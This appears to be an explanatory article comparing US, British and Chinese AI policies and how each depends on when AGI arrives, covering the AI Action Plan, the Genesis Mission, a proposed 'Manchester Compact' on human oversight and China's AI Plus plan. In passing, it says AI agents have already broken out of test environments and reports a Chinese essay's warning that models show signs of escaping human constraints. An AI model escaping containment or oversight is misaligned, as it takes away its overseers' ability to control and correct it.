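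In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended an even larger bet, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A programme with only that aim would be very hard to justify if AGI took another 30 years.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, depends less on when AGI arrives. It describes a race for global dominance and predicts that AI will bring new drugs, materials and sources of energy, but it sets no date for AGI. Its more than 90 measures include instructions for agencies to remove rules that slow AI down and to speed up permits for data centres. If AGI came late, the new power lines would still be useful, but many of the chips would be out of date, and towns would have lost some environmental protection for a benefit that had not arrived. If AGI came early, the plan would do too little for workers who lost their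 jobs, because it offers mainly retraining and research to help them.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, is the policy closest to the promise that AI will solve humanity's problems. It requires the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data, build AI agents that test hypotheses, and choose at least 20 national challenges for the agents to work on. None of this needs AGI, and well-organised data would help human scientists and specialised programs such as AlphaFold even if nobody ever built it.

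Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, put control of AI before its benefits in a speech on 30 November 2026. He warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, and he called on countries to agree that people must always stay in control, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

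Most of this compact would be worthwhile even if the tipping point were decades away, because AI agents have already broken out of test environments. The distraction argument applies better to the British AI bill that Burnham postponed. Business Quarter reported in December that he had indicated international principles should come first. If the talks take years, people in Britain will wait that long for protection from ordinary harms that Parliament could have dealt with alone.

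China's leaders publish their hopes and fears about AI in different documents. A November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is not a law, and it presents the explosion as a possibility without predicting a date.

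China's government set out its hopes for AI in the "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025. The plan aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices in key areas by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets concern the use of AI, so China could meet them without developing AGI. It could also meet them without helping people much, since a clinic can install an AI agent and still lack medicine for its patients.
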